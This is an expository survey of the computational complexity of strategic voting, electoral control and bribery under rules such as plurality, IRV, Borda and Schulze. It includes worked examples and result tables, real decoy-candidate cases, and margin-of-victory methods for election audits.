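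These results require the number of candidates to grow without limit. With three candidates there are only six rankings, and a coalition of a hundred can divide its ballots among them in about 97 million ways, few enough for a computer to try them all. This shortcut requires voters to be interchangeable, so it fails when votes have different weights, as they do among shareholders. Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm and Jérôme Lang showed in a 2007 paper that manipulation by a weighted coalition can be NP-hard with as few as three candidates.

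Under veto, the candidate with the fewest last-place votes wins, so a coalition may have to split its votes evenly between its favorite's two rivals. Suppose other shareholders have cast 21 votes putting P last and none putting A or B last. Four shareholders who want P to win hold 8, 10, 12 and 14 votes. They must cast at least 22 votes against each of A and B, and they have 44 in all, so they need an exact split. They can use 8 and 14 against A and 10 and 12 against B. If they held 6, 10, 14 and 14 instead, the closest split would be 20 to 24, and P could not win. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums is an NP-complete problem called partition.

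The following table is based on Conitzer and Walsh, who compiled the results from many papers. "Hard" means NP-hard, and the two columns for equal votes allow any number of candidates.

| Rule | One voter | Coalition with equal votes | Weighted coalition, three candidates | Weighted coalition, four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Veto | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
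| Two-round system | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Borda | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Minimax | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Ranked pairs | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Schulze | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| IRV | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Ranked pairs and Schulze are Condorcet rules. Ranked pairs locks in head-to-head victories from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already locked in. Schulze compares candidates through chains of victories, each chain being only as strong as its narrowest victory. Parkes and Xia, in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, list the Wikimedia Foundation, the Debian software project and the Pirate Parties of Sweden and Germany among the organisations that use Schulze. An organisation that wants manipulation to be computationally hard for a voter acting alone would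 prefer ranked pairs.

Only IRV is hard to manipulate in every column. Ranked pairs is hard for one voter to manipulate when there are many candidates, but for a weighted coalition it is easy with three or four candidates and hard with five. Hardness also depends on the manipulators' goal. Merely stopping a particular candidate from winning is easy for weighted coalitions under veto, the Borda rule and minimax, but still NP-hard under IRV with three or more candidates.

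Details that hardly affect honest elections can change these classifications. A lone voter can manipulate the Borda rule in polynomial time if officials break ties by drawing one of the tied candidates at random. If they instead draw a random ballot and elect whichever tied candidate it ranks highest, manipulation becomes NP-hard. IRV is hard for one voter to manipulate however officials break ties, but it loses this protection if voters may rank only a fixed number of candidates. Han and colleagues show that a manipulator then has few enough possible ballots to try them all. A voter who must list exactly three of 20 candidates has 6,840 options.

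### Making easy rules hard

If hardness is an advantage, one can try to add it to a rule. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed in 2003 that officials first pair off the candidates and eliminate the loser of each head-to-head contest. The survivors then compete under the original rule. This pre-round makes manipulation by a single voter NP-hard under several rules that are otherwise easy to manipulate, including plurality. A plurality voter normally chooses only a first place. With a pre-round, the ballot also affects who survives each pairing, and therefore where other voters' support ends up. Depending on when officials announce the pairings, the problem can become harder, beyond NP.

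Rules with several rounds of elimination are often computationally hard to manipulate. A lone voter can easily work out how to manipulate the Borda rule, but not Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the scores until one candidate is left. Edith Elkind and Helger Lipmaa built hybrids that run some rounds of one rule and then switch to another, and many that include the Borda rule or IRV are NP-hard to manipulate. Other designs hold a runoff between the winners of two rules, or leave voters uncertain which rule will apply. One design chooses the rule by treating the candidates' names as numbers.

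Such changes also affect sincere elections. In electorate 1, plurality elects A under honest voting. If a pre-round is added in which one of the three candidates sits out, B wins under any pairing, because only two candidates remain afterward and B beats either opponent. Most voters would welcome this change, since B is the Condorcet winner. But Conitzer and Walsh note that hybrids keep only some of the properties of the rules they combine, so each hybrid must be examined as a new rule. Choosing a rule by the candidates' names seems to offer an electorate nothing besides hardness.

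### What the proposal recommends

Bartholdi and colleagues wrote that voting rules should be "easy to use but hard to abuse". Officials should be able to find the winner in polynomial time, while finding a successful false ballot should be NP-hard. IRV, ranked pairs and second-order Copeland meet both conditions for a lone manipulator, but plurality, the Borda rule, minimax and Schulze do not. Bartholdi and colleagues also applied the idea to organisers, and other researchers extended it to bribers, since both have to compute their plans too.

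The first condition excludes some rules, including one proposed by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll. His rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on voters' ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Finding the winner under this rule is itself NP-hard. In *Voting and social choice*, a Georgia Tech page on his research, Bartholdi jokes that a candidate's term might expire before anyone could establish that the candidate had won.

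Computational hardness can also hinder election officials. Han and colleagues studied missing ballots to determine who could still win while postal votes were outstanding. In New York City's 2021 primary, officials took a month to certify the results, largely because of absentee ballots. Deciding whether the missing ballots could elect a given candidate is the same problem as deciding whether a coalition of manipulators could, so a rule that makes manipulation hard to compute may also make it hard for officials to forecast the result.

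Bartholdi and colleagues compared their aim to cryptography, where a message should be easy to read with the key and difficult to read without it, but they admitted that they had not achieved the same kind of security. A code should be dependably hard to break, whereas NP-hardness implies only that no fast algorithm works on every election, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. They thought that proving more was beyond the theory of their time, and relied on practical experience that NP-hard problems are difficult to solve.

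They also conceded that the protection disappears when there are few candidates. With ten, a computer can try all 3.6 million rankings, so the hardness result for a lone IRV voter offers little security in most elections to a single public office. Weighted votes make some rules NP-hard with only three candidates, but this protection is weak if the weights are small. In the veto example, a computer can work through the possible totals one by one unless the weights are very large numbers. Worst-case hardness is more relevant to choices with many options. Faliszewski and Procaccia mention search tools that treat web pages as candidates, though they add that software agents have the computing power to search persistently for false ballots.

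Although IRV is NP-hard to manipulate, voters can spot some opportunities without a computer. In electorate 2, A's voters can see that their favourite will lose the final and that ranking B first would give them a better result. Bartholdi and colleagues answered a related objection by pointing out that Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, like their own, does not show how many elections it applies to. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the older theorem as a reason for despair, but it gives no assurance about a particular election.

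They left open whether real elections are small enough, or real preferences regular enough, to make false ballots easy to find, and said that only experiments could settle this. They also accepted that effective shortcuts would make their proposal less useful in practice, and wrote that finding some would be very interesting. Other researchers have since found several, including for IRV.

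## Control: changing who stands and who votes

An organiser can change the result of an election without anyone casting a false ballot. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) asked how much computation this takes, as they also did for strategic voting. In their model, published in 1992, the organiser knows every voter's ranking, expects everyone to vote sincerely, and wants a chosen candidate, P, to win without a tie. Assuming full information is again deliberately generous to the organiser.

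### Seven ways to change an election

| Type of control | What the organiser does | Similar practice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | Brings in candidates from a pool of possible entrants | Recruiting a spoiler to split a rival's vote |
| Deleting candidates | Removes up to a given number of candidates | Disqualifying rivals or pressing them to withdraw |
| Partitioning candidates | Sends some candidates through a preliminary vote, whose winner then faces the rest | A qualifying round that some contestants skip |
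| Run-off partition of candidates | Splits all the candidates between two preliminary votes, whose winners meet | Two semi-finals and a final |
| Adding voters | Registers up to a given number of new voters | Turnout drives |
| Deleting voters | Keeps up to a given number of voters away | Disenfranchisement |
| Partitioning voters | Splits the voters into two groups that each nominate a candidate, then lets everyone choose between the nominees | Nominating committees and, more loosely, districting |

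Some milder practices fit the same definitions. According to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), persuading people to abstain amounts to deleting voters, and deciding which bills reach an agenda to adding or deleting candidates. *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* describes partitioning voters as only "remotely related" to gerrymandering. In the model, the organiser can group voters regardless of where they live and the whole electorate votes in the final, whereas real districts have geographic boundaries and usually fill separate seats.

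*Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives an example of partitioning candidates under plurality. Three voters rank C>A>B>D, two rank A>D>B>C and two rank B>D>A>C, so C wins with three votes. An organiser who prefers A can hold two semi-finals, A against C and B against D. A beats C by 4 to 3 and B beats D by 5 to 2. A then beats B in the final by 5 to 2.

A partition also needs a rule for ties in the preliminary votes. Under the "ties eliminate" rule, none of the tied candidates advances, and under "ties promote", they all do. In another of their examples, two voters rank A>B>C, two rank B>A>C and one ranks C>A>B. The organiser puts C's only supporter in the first group and the other four voters in the second. C wins the first group, while A and B tie in the second. If ties eliminate, C has no opponent in the final and wins, although four of the five voters rank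 C last. If ties promote, all three reach the final and C comes last.

Bartholdi and colleagues studied constructive control, in which the organiser wants a particular candidate to win. Hemaspaandra and colleagues introduced destructive control, in which the organiser wants to stop a particular candidate from winning outright. The organiser may not delete that candidate, since this would make the task trivial.

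### Four verdicts

A rule is immune to a type of control if the organiser can never succeed with it, and susceptible if the organiser sometimes can. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can always determine whether control is possible, and resistant if determining this is NP-hard.

In the table below, the first letter in each cell is for constructive control and the second is for destructive control. I means immune, V means vulnerable and R means resistant.

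| Type of control | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval | Copeland | Llull | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding any number of candidates | R, R | I, V | I, V | R, V | V, V | R, R |
| Adding a limited number of candidates | R, R | I, V | I, V | R, V | R, V | R, R |
| Deleting candidates | R, R | V, I | V, I | R, V | R, V | R, R |
| Either partition of candidates, ties eliminate | R, R | V, I | V, I | R, V | R, V | R, R |
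| Either partition of candidates, ties promote | R, R | V, I | I, I | R, V | R, V | R, R |
| Adding voters | V, V | R, V | R, V | R, R | R, R | R, V |
| Deleting voters | V, V | R, V | R, V | R, R | R, R | R, V |
| Partitioning voters, ties eliminate | V, V | R, V | R, V | R, R | R, R | R, R |
| Partitioning voters, ties promote | R, R | R, V | R, V | R, R | R, R | R, R |

"Condorcet" here means the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise elects nobody. Llull's rule is the same as Copeland's except that two candidates who tie head-to-head each get a full point instead of half a point. Under fallback voting, each voter ranks only the candidates they approve of. Officials count first places, then first and second places together, and so on until somebody has a majority. If nobody gets one, the candidate with the most approvals wins.

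The first three columns combine the results of Bartholdi and colleagues with those of Hemaspaandra and colleagues. The columns for Copeland and Llull come from Piotr Faliszewski and co-authors, and the column for fallback comes from Gábor Erdélyi and co-authors. Normalised range voting, which stretches each voter's scores to fill the whole scale, has the same results as fallback. In March 2026 Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected a proof about destructive partition of voters under approval voting, but the result did not change.

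If adding a spoiler makes P win, deleting the spoiler stops P from winning. A rule is therefore immune to constructive control by adding candidates exactly when it is immune to destructive control by deleting them, as the Condorcet and approval columns show.

No sensible rule is immune to every form of control. If a rule elects a candidate who stands alone, an organiser who can delete enough candidates can make anyone win. Immunity to adding voters would not be desirable, because enough new supporters ought to be able to elect their candidate.

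### Why adding candidates cannot create a Condorcet winner

If candidate P is not already the Condorcet winner, the organiser cannot make P one by adding candidates. Some rival Q already beats or ties P head to head, and new candidates do not change how any voter ranks P against Q. To stop a Condorcet winner, the organiser only has to add a possible entrant who beats or ties that candidate, if there is one.

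The bare Condorcet rule has this immunity, but a Condorcet rule that always elects somebody may not. The altered ballots from electorate 1, on which A's 46 voters rank A>C>B, provide an example if we now treat them as sincere. Without C, B beats A by 54 to 46. When C enters, the three candidates form a cycle and minimax elects A.

Approval voting is immune because a candidate's total does not depend on who else stands, provided voters keep the same approvals when the field changes. Their approvals may change if they approve of every candidate they rate at or above the average of those standing. Suppose 60 voters rate A at 100 and B at 60, while 40 rate B at 100 and A at 0. Each group approves only its favourite, and A wins by 60 to 40. If a candidate whom everybody rates at 0 then joins, the average for the 60 voters falls from 80 to about 53, so they approve of B as well, and B wins by 100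 to 60.

### Why choosing spoilers is hard under plurality

The effect of one new candidate under plurality can depend on which others enter. Bartholdi and colleagues use this to build a puzzle into an election. One of their examples has 59 voters and three candidates: P, P's main rival R, and D. The organiser may add any of five others, numbered 1 to 5.

- 13 voters rank P first, 12 rank R first and 15 rank D first.
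- Nine voters each put a different trio of numbered candidates at the top and R next. Between them they have every possible trio except 1, 3 and 4.
- For each numbered candidate, two voters rank that candidate first. One of them puts P second and the other puts R second.

| Candidates added | P | R | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 26 | 15 | R wins |
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 16 | 15 | P and R tie |
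| 1, 2 and 5 | 15 | 14 | 15 | P and D tie |
| 2 and 5 | 16 | 15 | 15 | P wins |

Every new candidate takes one vote from P and one from R. R also loses each trio voter who has at least one of their three favourites on the ballot. P starts eight votes behind R, so P can win only if all nine trio voters abandon R. Adding three candidates would bring P down to D's level, so the organiser has to find two candidates who between them appear in every trio, and the only such pair is 2 and 5.

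This is an instance of hitting set, an NP-complete problem, and the same construction works for any number of candidates and groups. With five possible entrants, the organiser can check all 32 combinations by hand, but with 40 there are more than a trillion.

Working out which voters to delete under plurality is simple because each ballot counts for only one candidate. For every rival level with P or ahead, the organiser removes just enough of that rival's supporters to leave them one vote behind P. To elect C in electorate 1, who has 10 first places, the organiser must remove 37 of A's 46 voters and 35 of B's 44. That is 72 people, and removing fewer would not work. "Vulnerable" here means only that this calculation is easy, not that keeping 72 per cent of the electorate at home would be.

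Under Condorcet voting the difficulty is reversed. Deleting candidates is easy, since the organiser removes everyone who beats or ties P, but deleting voters is hard because each voter affects all the head-to-head contests at once. Removing two voters can have effects that add up in one contest and cancel out in another.

Candidate control can be computationally hard even with few voters. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) reports that, under Copeland's rule, control by deleting candidates is NP-complete with only six voters, and control by adding candidates is NP-complete with eight. Both results require that the number of candidates be unbounded.

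An organiser may also add or delete parties to help a coalition, which *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) studies for elections where each voter votes for one party. Only adding coalition parties or deleting opposition ones can help. Adding an opposition party can only take votes from the coalition or move votes between opposition parties, and deleting a coalition party cannot help either. The paper finds that working out which coalition parties to add or which opposition parties to delete is hard in general, even when the number of parties to change is small.

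### Clones

Spoilers do the most damage when they closely resemble an existing candidate. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, though voters may order them differently. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a voting rule should be independent of clones, meaning that adding or removing a clone should not change whether one of the clones wins, or which other candidate wins if no clone does.

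Suppose 60 voters prefer B to A and 40 prefer A to B. If a clone of B enters and splits B's support evenly, plurality elects A with 40 votes against 30 and 30. Under the Borda rule, a clone of A can make A win. If A2 enters and every voter ranks A2 just below A, A wins with 140 points against 120 for B and 40 for A2. Parties would therefore have a reason to run one candidate under plurality and several under the Borda rule.

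IRV is independent of clones, except when there are ties. When it eliminates a clone, that clone's ballots pass to another clone, so the group's votes stay together until only one clone is left. Schulze and ranked pairs are also independent of clones, although ranked pairs needs a suitable way of breaking ties. Plurality, the two-round system, the Borda rule, Copeland's rule and minimax are not. Under approval voting, adding a clone makes no difference if each voter approves of all the clones or none.

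The simple form of Condorcet-IRV also lacks the property, as electorate 2 shows. B is the Condorcet winner there, so both minimax and Condorcet-IRV elect B. Suppose three clones replace B, and 34 voters rank them B1>B2>B3, 33 rank them B2>B3>B1 and 33 rank them B3>B1>B2. Each clone still beats A and C but loses to another clone, with at least 66 voters against it. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, so Condorcet-IRV falls back on IRV and elects C. Minimax elects A, whose worst defeat has only 60 voters against it, even though those 60 rank A last. Ranked pairs elects B1, because it locks in the two larger victories among the clones and skips the third.

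A rule that is independent of clones can still be vulnerable to other kinds of spoiler. In electorate 2, A is not a clone of B or C, but A's presence makes C win instead of B under IRV.

### Decoy candidates

In 2010 *The New York Times* reported that a Republican operative in Arizona had recruited drifters and homeless people to run for office as Green Party candidates. Democrats complained that the aim was to take votes from their candidates. This is close to control by adding candidates, because voters who like the Greens' policies may sincerely choose a Green over a Democrat.

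A scheme in Florida relied on two candidates sharing a surname. In 2020 José Javier Rodríguez, a Democratic state senator in Miami, lost his seat by 32 votes. Alex Rodriguez, who had no party and did not campaign, received more than 6,000. Frank Artiles, a former Republican state senator, had paid Alex Rodriguez to stand, and in 2024 a jury convicted Artiles on campaign finance charges.

Ranked ballots with a clone-independent rule could weaken the first tactic, because a Green voter's ballot could pass to the Democrat. They would be less reliable against the second tactic, because the ballot of a voter who mistook one Rodriguez for the other would reach the right one only if the voter had ranked him second. Models of control assume that voters know whom they are voting for, so they leave out this kind of mistake.

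### Types that turn out to be the same

The seven types of control become eleven because each kind of partition has two tie rules and adding candidates has two versions. Each of the eleven can be constructive or destructive, and researchers differ over whether a tied winner counts as a winner, which makes 44 standard types. For years, researchers treated all 44 as different problems and classified them one at a time.

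In 2020 Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Curtis Menton found seven pairs of control types where, under every voting rule, the organiser can succeed in exactly the same elections with either type. Six of the pairs come from four destructive types that partition candidates and eliminate those who tie. If some partition stops a candidate P from winning, then at some stage P failed to win outright against a particular set of rivals. The organiser can put P and exactly those rivals into one preliminary vote, where P loses or ties and is eliminated. This works whether the other candidates hold their own preliminary vote or go straight to the final.

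Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, compared all 322 pairs of control types that take the same kind of input and proved that no others coincide under every rule. They found 14 further pairs that coincide under approval voting, one under veto and none under plurality. They point out that several earlier papers had unknowingly proved the same result twice.

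*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* extended the comparison to seven more rules in 2026 and found 64 new coincidences. Of these, 55 occur under ranked pairs. The version studied never returns a tie, so control types that differ only in how they treat ties coincide. The paper also proves that no constructive type coincides with a destructive type under any rule. With one candidate, one voter and nothing to add or delete, the candidate either wins, which meets only the constructive goal, or does not win, which meets only the destructive goal.

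### Is it sound to count resistances?

Carleton and colleagues describe "something of a race" to find rules that resist as many types of control as possible. The table has 22 entries for each rule if the two candidate partitions are counted separately. Fallback is resistant in 20 of them, plurality in 16, Copeland's rule in 15 and Llull's in 14. Condorcet and approval voting are each resistant in only four.

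One pair of control types in the table always coincides, the two destructive partitions of candidates in which ties eliminate. If they count as one type, plurality's total drops to 15, level with Copeland's rule. Carleton and colleagues see a case for either method. Counting both gives extra weight to one problem, but the organiser carries out two different procedures, and a rule that resists both blocks two lines of attack. They also note that merging identical types would leave rules scored on different numbers of types, since which types coincide depends on the rule.

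Their more basic objection is that a count gives every type of control equal weight. They recommend finding out which attacks are likely in a given setting and choosing a rule that resists as many of them as possible. Hemaspaandra and colleagues had reached a similar view after comparing plurality, Condorcet and approval voting and finding none best overall.

This objection seems decisive, and the count has other faults. It leaves out immunity, which is better than resistance and which approval voting has in nine entries and Condorcet voting in seven. It also rewards complexity for its own sake. Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe showed in 2009 how to combine familiar rules into one that resists every standard type of control, but nobody proposes using that combined rule in real elections.

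Plurality shows most clearly why a high count of resistances can mislead. Fourteen of its 16 resistances concern changes to the list of candidates, yet it is the rule under which a single spoiler most obviously changes results. An organiser with one decoy in mind has no hard problem to solve. Bartholdi and colleagues claimed protection for plurality only when there are "sufficiently many" candidates, and Rothe and Lena Schend have since solved some NP-hard control problems quickly in experiments. For a single-office election with half a dozen candidates, it is more useful to know whether a rule is independent of clones and how often a candidate can change the winner by entering or leaving. Green-Armytage has estimated that frequency by simulation.

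## Bribery: changing other people's votes

To make C win electorate 1 under plurality, an organiser would have to keep 72 of the 100 voters away. A briber could do the same by paying 24 voters. If 13 of A's voters and 11 of B's switch to C, C wins with 34 votes against 33 each for A and B.

Faliszewski and colleagues studied bribery both when all voters have the same price and when each has their own. They also studied bribery when votes have unequal weight, as shareholders' votes do. The briber succeeds if the preferred candidate wins or ties for first place.

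Unlike a manipulating group, a briber can recruit voters who would oppose the result. In electorate 2, eight of A's voters could make B win under IRV by compromising, but a briber needs only six of C's supporters. If those six rank B first, B has 31 first places to C's 29, so C drops out and B beats A by 60 to 40. Choosing which voters to bribe adds to the work, however, since there are about 80 sextillion ways to pick 24 people out of a hundred.

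A briber who can afford every ballot can make P win under any rule that lets P win on some profile. Immunity to strategic voting does not protect a rule from bribery. A dictatorship has that immunity but is the cheapest rule to corrupt, because the briber has to pay only one person. Rules can still differ in how much a successful bribe costs and how hard it is to work out whom to pay.

### Buying a plurality election

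When all votes have equal weight and equal prices, the bribery problem is easy to solve under plurality. The briber takes a vote from whoever is leading, gives it to P, and repeats this until P is level or ahead. In electorate 1, this method finds the 24 bribes that elect C.

The method needs more care when votes have different weights. In an example from Faliszewski and colleagues, A has two supporters with four votes each, B has one with five, and P has one with two. The briber can pay one person. Buying B's supporter leaves A ahead of P by 8 to 7, but buying one of A's supporters gives P six votes, B five and A four. The briber can avoid the wrong choice by fixing P's final total in advance. For each total worth trying, the briber buys the heaviest supporters of every rival who exceeds it until no rival does, and then the heaviest remaining voters until P reaches it. When voters have equal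 weights but different prices, the briber buys the cheapest voters instead. Both versions run in polynomial time.

With weights and prices together, the problem is NP-hard even for two candidates. Suppose the four shareholders from the earlier veto example, with 8, 10, 12 and 14 votes, all support C. Each charges $1,000 a vote, and the briber has $22,000. P needs 22 of the 44 votes to tie, and the briber can afford exactly 22, so the briber must find shareholders whose votes add up to 22. This is the partition problem again. As before, the problem is easy if either the weights or the prices are small whole numbers. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that voters set the prices and may well keep them low.

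A cautious briber might buy no votes for P, because a sudden surge for P might look suspicious, and only move votes among P's rivals. In electorate 1, B wins under plurality if three of A's voters switch to C. Planning this kind of bribery is easy when voters have different prices but NP-hard when their votes have different weights.

### Approval voting

Manipulating approval voting takes no calculation, since a group that wants P to win approves P and nobody else. But bribery is NP-hard, even when all votes count equally and all voters have the same price. The proof again uses the puzzle of choosing four groups of three that include each of twelve people exactly once, here from a list of twelve groups. Each person becomes a rival with 13 approvals, while P has eight. For each group, one voter approves its three members, and every other voter approves a single candidate. Four bribes can raise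 P to at most 12 approvals, so each of the twelve rivals must lose at least one. No ballot approves more than three rivals, so the four bribed voters must be ones whose groups together include every rival exactly once, which solves the puzzle.

This hardness disappears if the briber pays for each approval that a voter adds or withdraws, instead of for the whole ballot. Each purchase then affects only one candidate, so the briber can buy the cheapest changes for each candidate separately. Whether approval voting counts as resistant therefore depends on how voters charge, which the people choosing a voting rule can't control.

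### Paying for each change

A voter might agree to exchange their second and third choices but refuse to reverse their whole ballot. In *Swap Bribery*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009) therefore put a price on each exchange of two neighbouring candidates on a ballot. Prices can differ between voters and between pairs of candidates. Turning A>B>C into C>B>A takes three exchanges, one for each pair. The cheapest way to turn one ranking into another is to exchange, exactly once, each pair that the two rankings order differently. In electorate 1, one exchange on each of two ballots is enough to make B the plurality winner. Making C win takes 48 exchanges, two on each of 24 ballots that rank C last.

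Swap bribery is easy under plurality and veto. It is NP-hard for most other familiar rules, partly because coalitional manipulation is a special case of swap bribery. If swaps on the manipulators' ballots are free and swaps on all other ballots cost more than the budget, the briber faces the same problem as the coalition. Any rule that is NP-hard for a coalition to manipulate, such as the Borda rule or IRV, is therefore NP-hard to attack by swap bribery. As with manipulation, the protection depends on having many candidates. When the number of candidates is fixed, Elkind and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for every rule that treats voters equally and is quick to count.

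In shift bribery, the briber may only pay voters to move P up. Under the Borda rule in electorate 1, A trails B by 136 points to 144, and each of B's voters who moves A into first place closes the gap by two. Five such moves make A the winner by 141 to 139. With many candidates the problem is NP-hard, because each step up takes a point from one particular rival and P has to catch them all. However, Elkind and colleagues give a fast algorithm that never spends more than twice the minimum. It relies on a limit to how much P can gain. If the cheapest plan moves P up ten places in total, P gains at most 20 points on any rival, ten from rising and ten from that rival's falls, so moving P up any 20 places would also be enough.

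Both problems also describe legal campaigning. A campaign spends money to persuade groups of voters, some groups are harder to persuade than others, and small changes of mind cost less than large ones. Shift bribery corresponds to promoting one's own candidate without discussing how the others compare. Elkind and colleagues say they want efficient algorithms for campaign managers, but they also present NP-hardness as a first step towards rules that resist dishonest bribers. Because the mathematical problem is the same in both cases, a rule that makes bribes hard to plan makes persuasion equally hard to plan, so this hardness is at best a mixed reason to choose the rule.

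### The margin of victory

Election officials can use the same calculations to find the margin of victory, which is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter the winner. Under plurality, it is about half the leader's advantage over the runner-up. In an example from *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Rivest, Shen and Xia, 2011), B has 15 votes, A has 10 and C has 4, so the margin is three.

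The margin matters because voting machines make errors. To check a result, officials can compare a random sample of paper ballots with the electronic records and hold a full recount if too many disagree. A risk-limiting audit keeps the chance of confirming a wrong winner below a set level while checking as few ballots as possible. It needs a smaller sample when the margin is larger.

Under IRV, the final-round result can overstate how many ballots must change to alter the winner. C wins electorate 2 by 60 to 40 in the final, and reversing that would take eleven changed ballots, but six are enough to eliminate C earlier. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case from Balmain in New South Wales in 2011. The Greens beat the Liberals in the final by 2,477 votes, so 1,239 changed ballots would have reversed it. But the Greens had survived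 the previous round by only 775 votes over Labor, and 388 changed ballots could have eliminated them then.

Xia proved in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (2012) that, under IRV, even deciding whether changing a single ballot could alter the winner is NP-complete. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a lone manipulator can make P win. It adds a candidate D just below P on all the other voters' ballots, then enough voters who rank D first to give D a majority of one. If one of D's supporters defects, D still reaches the final round and can lose it only to P. To change the winner, the defector therefore needs a ballot that gets P into the final round, which is the manipulator's original problem.

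The table combines results from Elkind and colleagues with results from Xia. "Hard" means NP-hard when there can be any number of candidates.

| Rule | Swap bribery | Shift bribery | Margin of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Veto | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Borda | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Minimax | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Copeland | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Hardness is a disadvantage when auditors need to compute the margin of victory. Rivest and colleagues list high complexity as desirable for bribery and manipulation, but low complexity as desirable for the margin of victory. Xia makes the same point, and notes that results showing that hardness fails to protect elections are good news for auditors. Under minimax, auditors can estimate the margin to within a factor of two in polynomial time. Under IRV and ranked pairs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee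 that accuracy unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

A voting rule can be both easy to audit and hard to bribe, because an auditor asks whether anyone else could have won, while a briber usually wants a particular candidate to win. Under approval voting, only one rival has to overtake the winner to change the result, so officials can easily compute the margin by checking the rivals one at a time. Working out how to elect a particular candidate by bribery, however, is NP-hard. A briber who only wants to unseat the winner still faces the same easy problem as the auditor.

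Auditors have found a practical method for IRV despite the hardness of the problem. In *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011) search through the orders in which candidates could drop out, working backwards from the final round. For each partial order, they calculate a minimum number of ballots that would have to change, and discard the order if that number is no lower than the best complete solution so far. Their program solved 24 of 25 American elections but ran for twelve hours without solving San Francisco's 2007 contest for mayor, which had 18 candidates. Blom and colleagues discard more orders early. They solved that election in 1.3 seconds and took at most about five seconds on each of 29 elections, one of which had 36 candidates.

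In 26 of the 29 elections, the final round gave the correct margin. The largest relative error was in Aspen's 2009 council election, where changing 35 of the 2,544 ballots could have altered the result, although the final round gave a margin of 162. Blom and colleagues adapted their program to find the smallest number of added or removed ballots that would alter the result, which helps when ballots are missing or people have voted twice. A briber could use the same programs, but as Xia observes, bribers usually know only part of what voters intend, whereas auditors have all the electronic ballots.

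Xia also proved that if voters' rankings are independent draws from the same distribution, and every ranking has some chance of occurring, the margin almost always grows in proportion to either the number of voters or its square root. This holds for all the rules in the table and for IRV. In a large electorate, a briber may therefore need to recruit many people even when the calculation is easy, and each of them could report the scheme.

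### How secure real winners are

The margin of victory counts a slight change to a ballot the same as a complete reversal. Suppose A beats B by 50 votes to 49 under plurality. The margin is one, because B would win if one of A's voters switched to B. If A's voters all rank B second, one of them could easily switch, but the margin is still one if they all rank B last and the switch would require a complete change of mind.

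*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) uses a finer measure. It replaces each ballot with a random ranking, and a ranking is less likely the more exchanges it takes to reach it from the original ballot. The noise level runs from 0, where nothing changes, to 1, where every ranking is equally likely. An election's score is the noise level at which the original winner's chance of winning first drops below half.

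They applied this to 38 Formula 1 seasons, treating each race as a voter who ranks the drivers. The average score was only 0.36. In the 2007 season, an average of five random exchanges across all the races made the champion lose 22 per cent of the time.

Winners were safer in political elections. Here each constituency counts as a voter who ranks the parties by their local results, and the party that comes first in the most constituencies wins. Among 1,317 Polish town councils elected in 2014, 124 had ties for first place. The rest had an average score of 0.78, and only seven scored below 0.2. Ten of twelve British general elections between 1974 and 2019 scored at least 0.9. The outlier was February 1974, which scored 0.07. Labour won 301 seats to the Conservatives' 297, and after about 13 random exchanges among 635 constituencies, it had a 12 per cent chance of losing its lead.

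These scores are a poor guide to how many individual ballots would have to change, because reversing two parties in one constituency may take a handful of votes or many thousands. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in Formula 1, where a close finish ought to be easier to reverse than a distant one.

They also compared rules on artificial elections with ten candidates and a hundred voters. When voters broadly agreed, winners under Copeland's rule and the Borda rule withstood the most noise and winners under plurality the least, with IRV second from last. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) reports that plurality winners also become more fragile as the number of candidates grows. The Borda rule does well here because random errors on different ballots tend to cancel out. A briber or a group burying a rival makes all the changes in the same direction, so a rule that withstands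 random errors may not withstand an attack.

### Committees, coalitions and budgets

*Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (Barr, Aumann and Kraus, 2025) extends these problems to elections with several winners. The briber wants a coalition of parties to win as many seats as possible, or wants to help one party while securing a majority for the coalition. Some versions can be solved in polynomial time and others are NP-hard.

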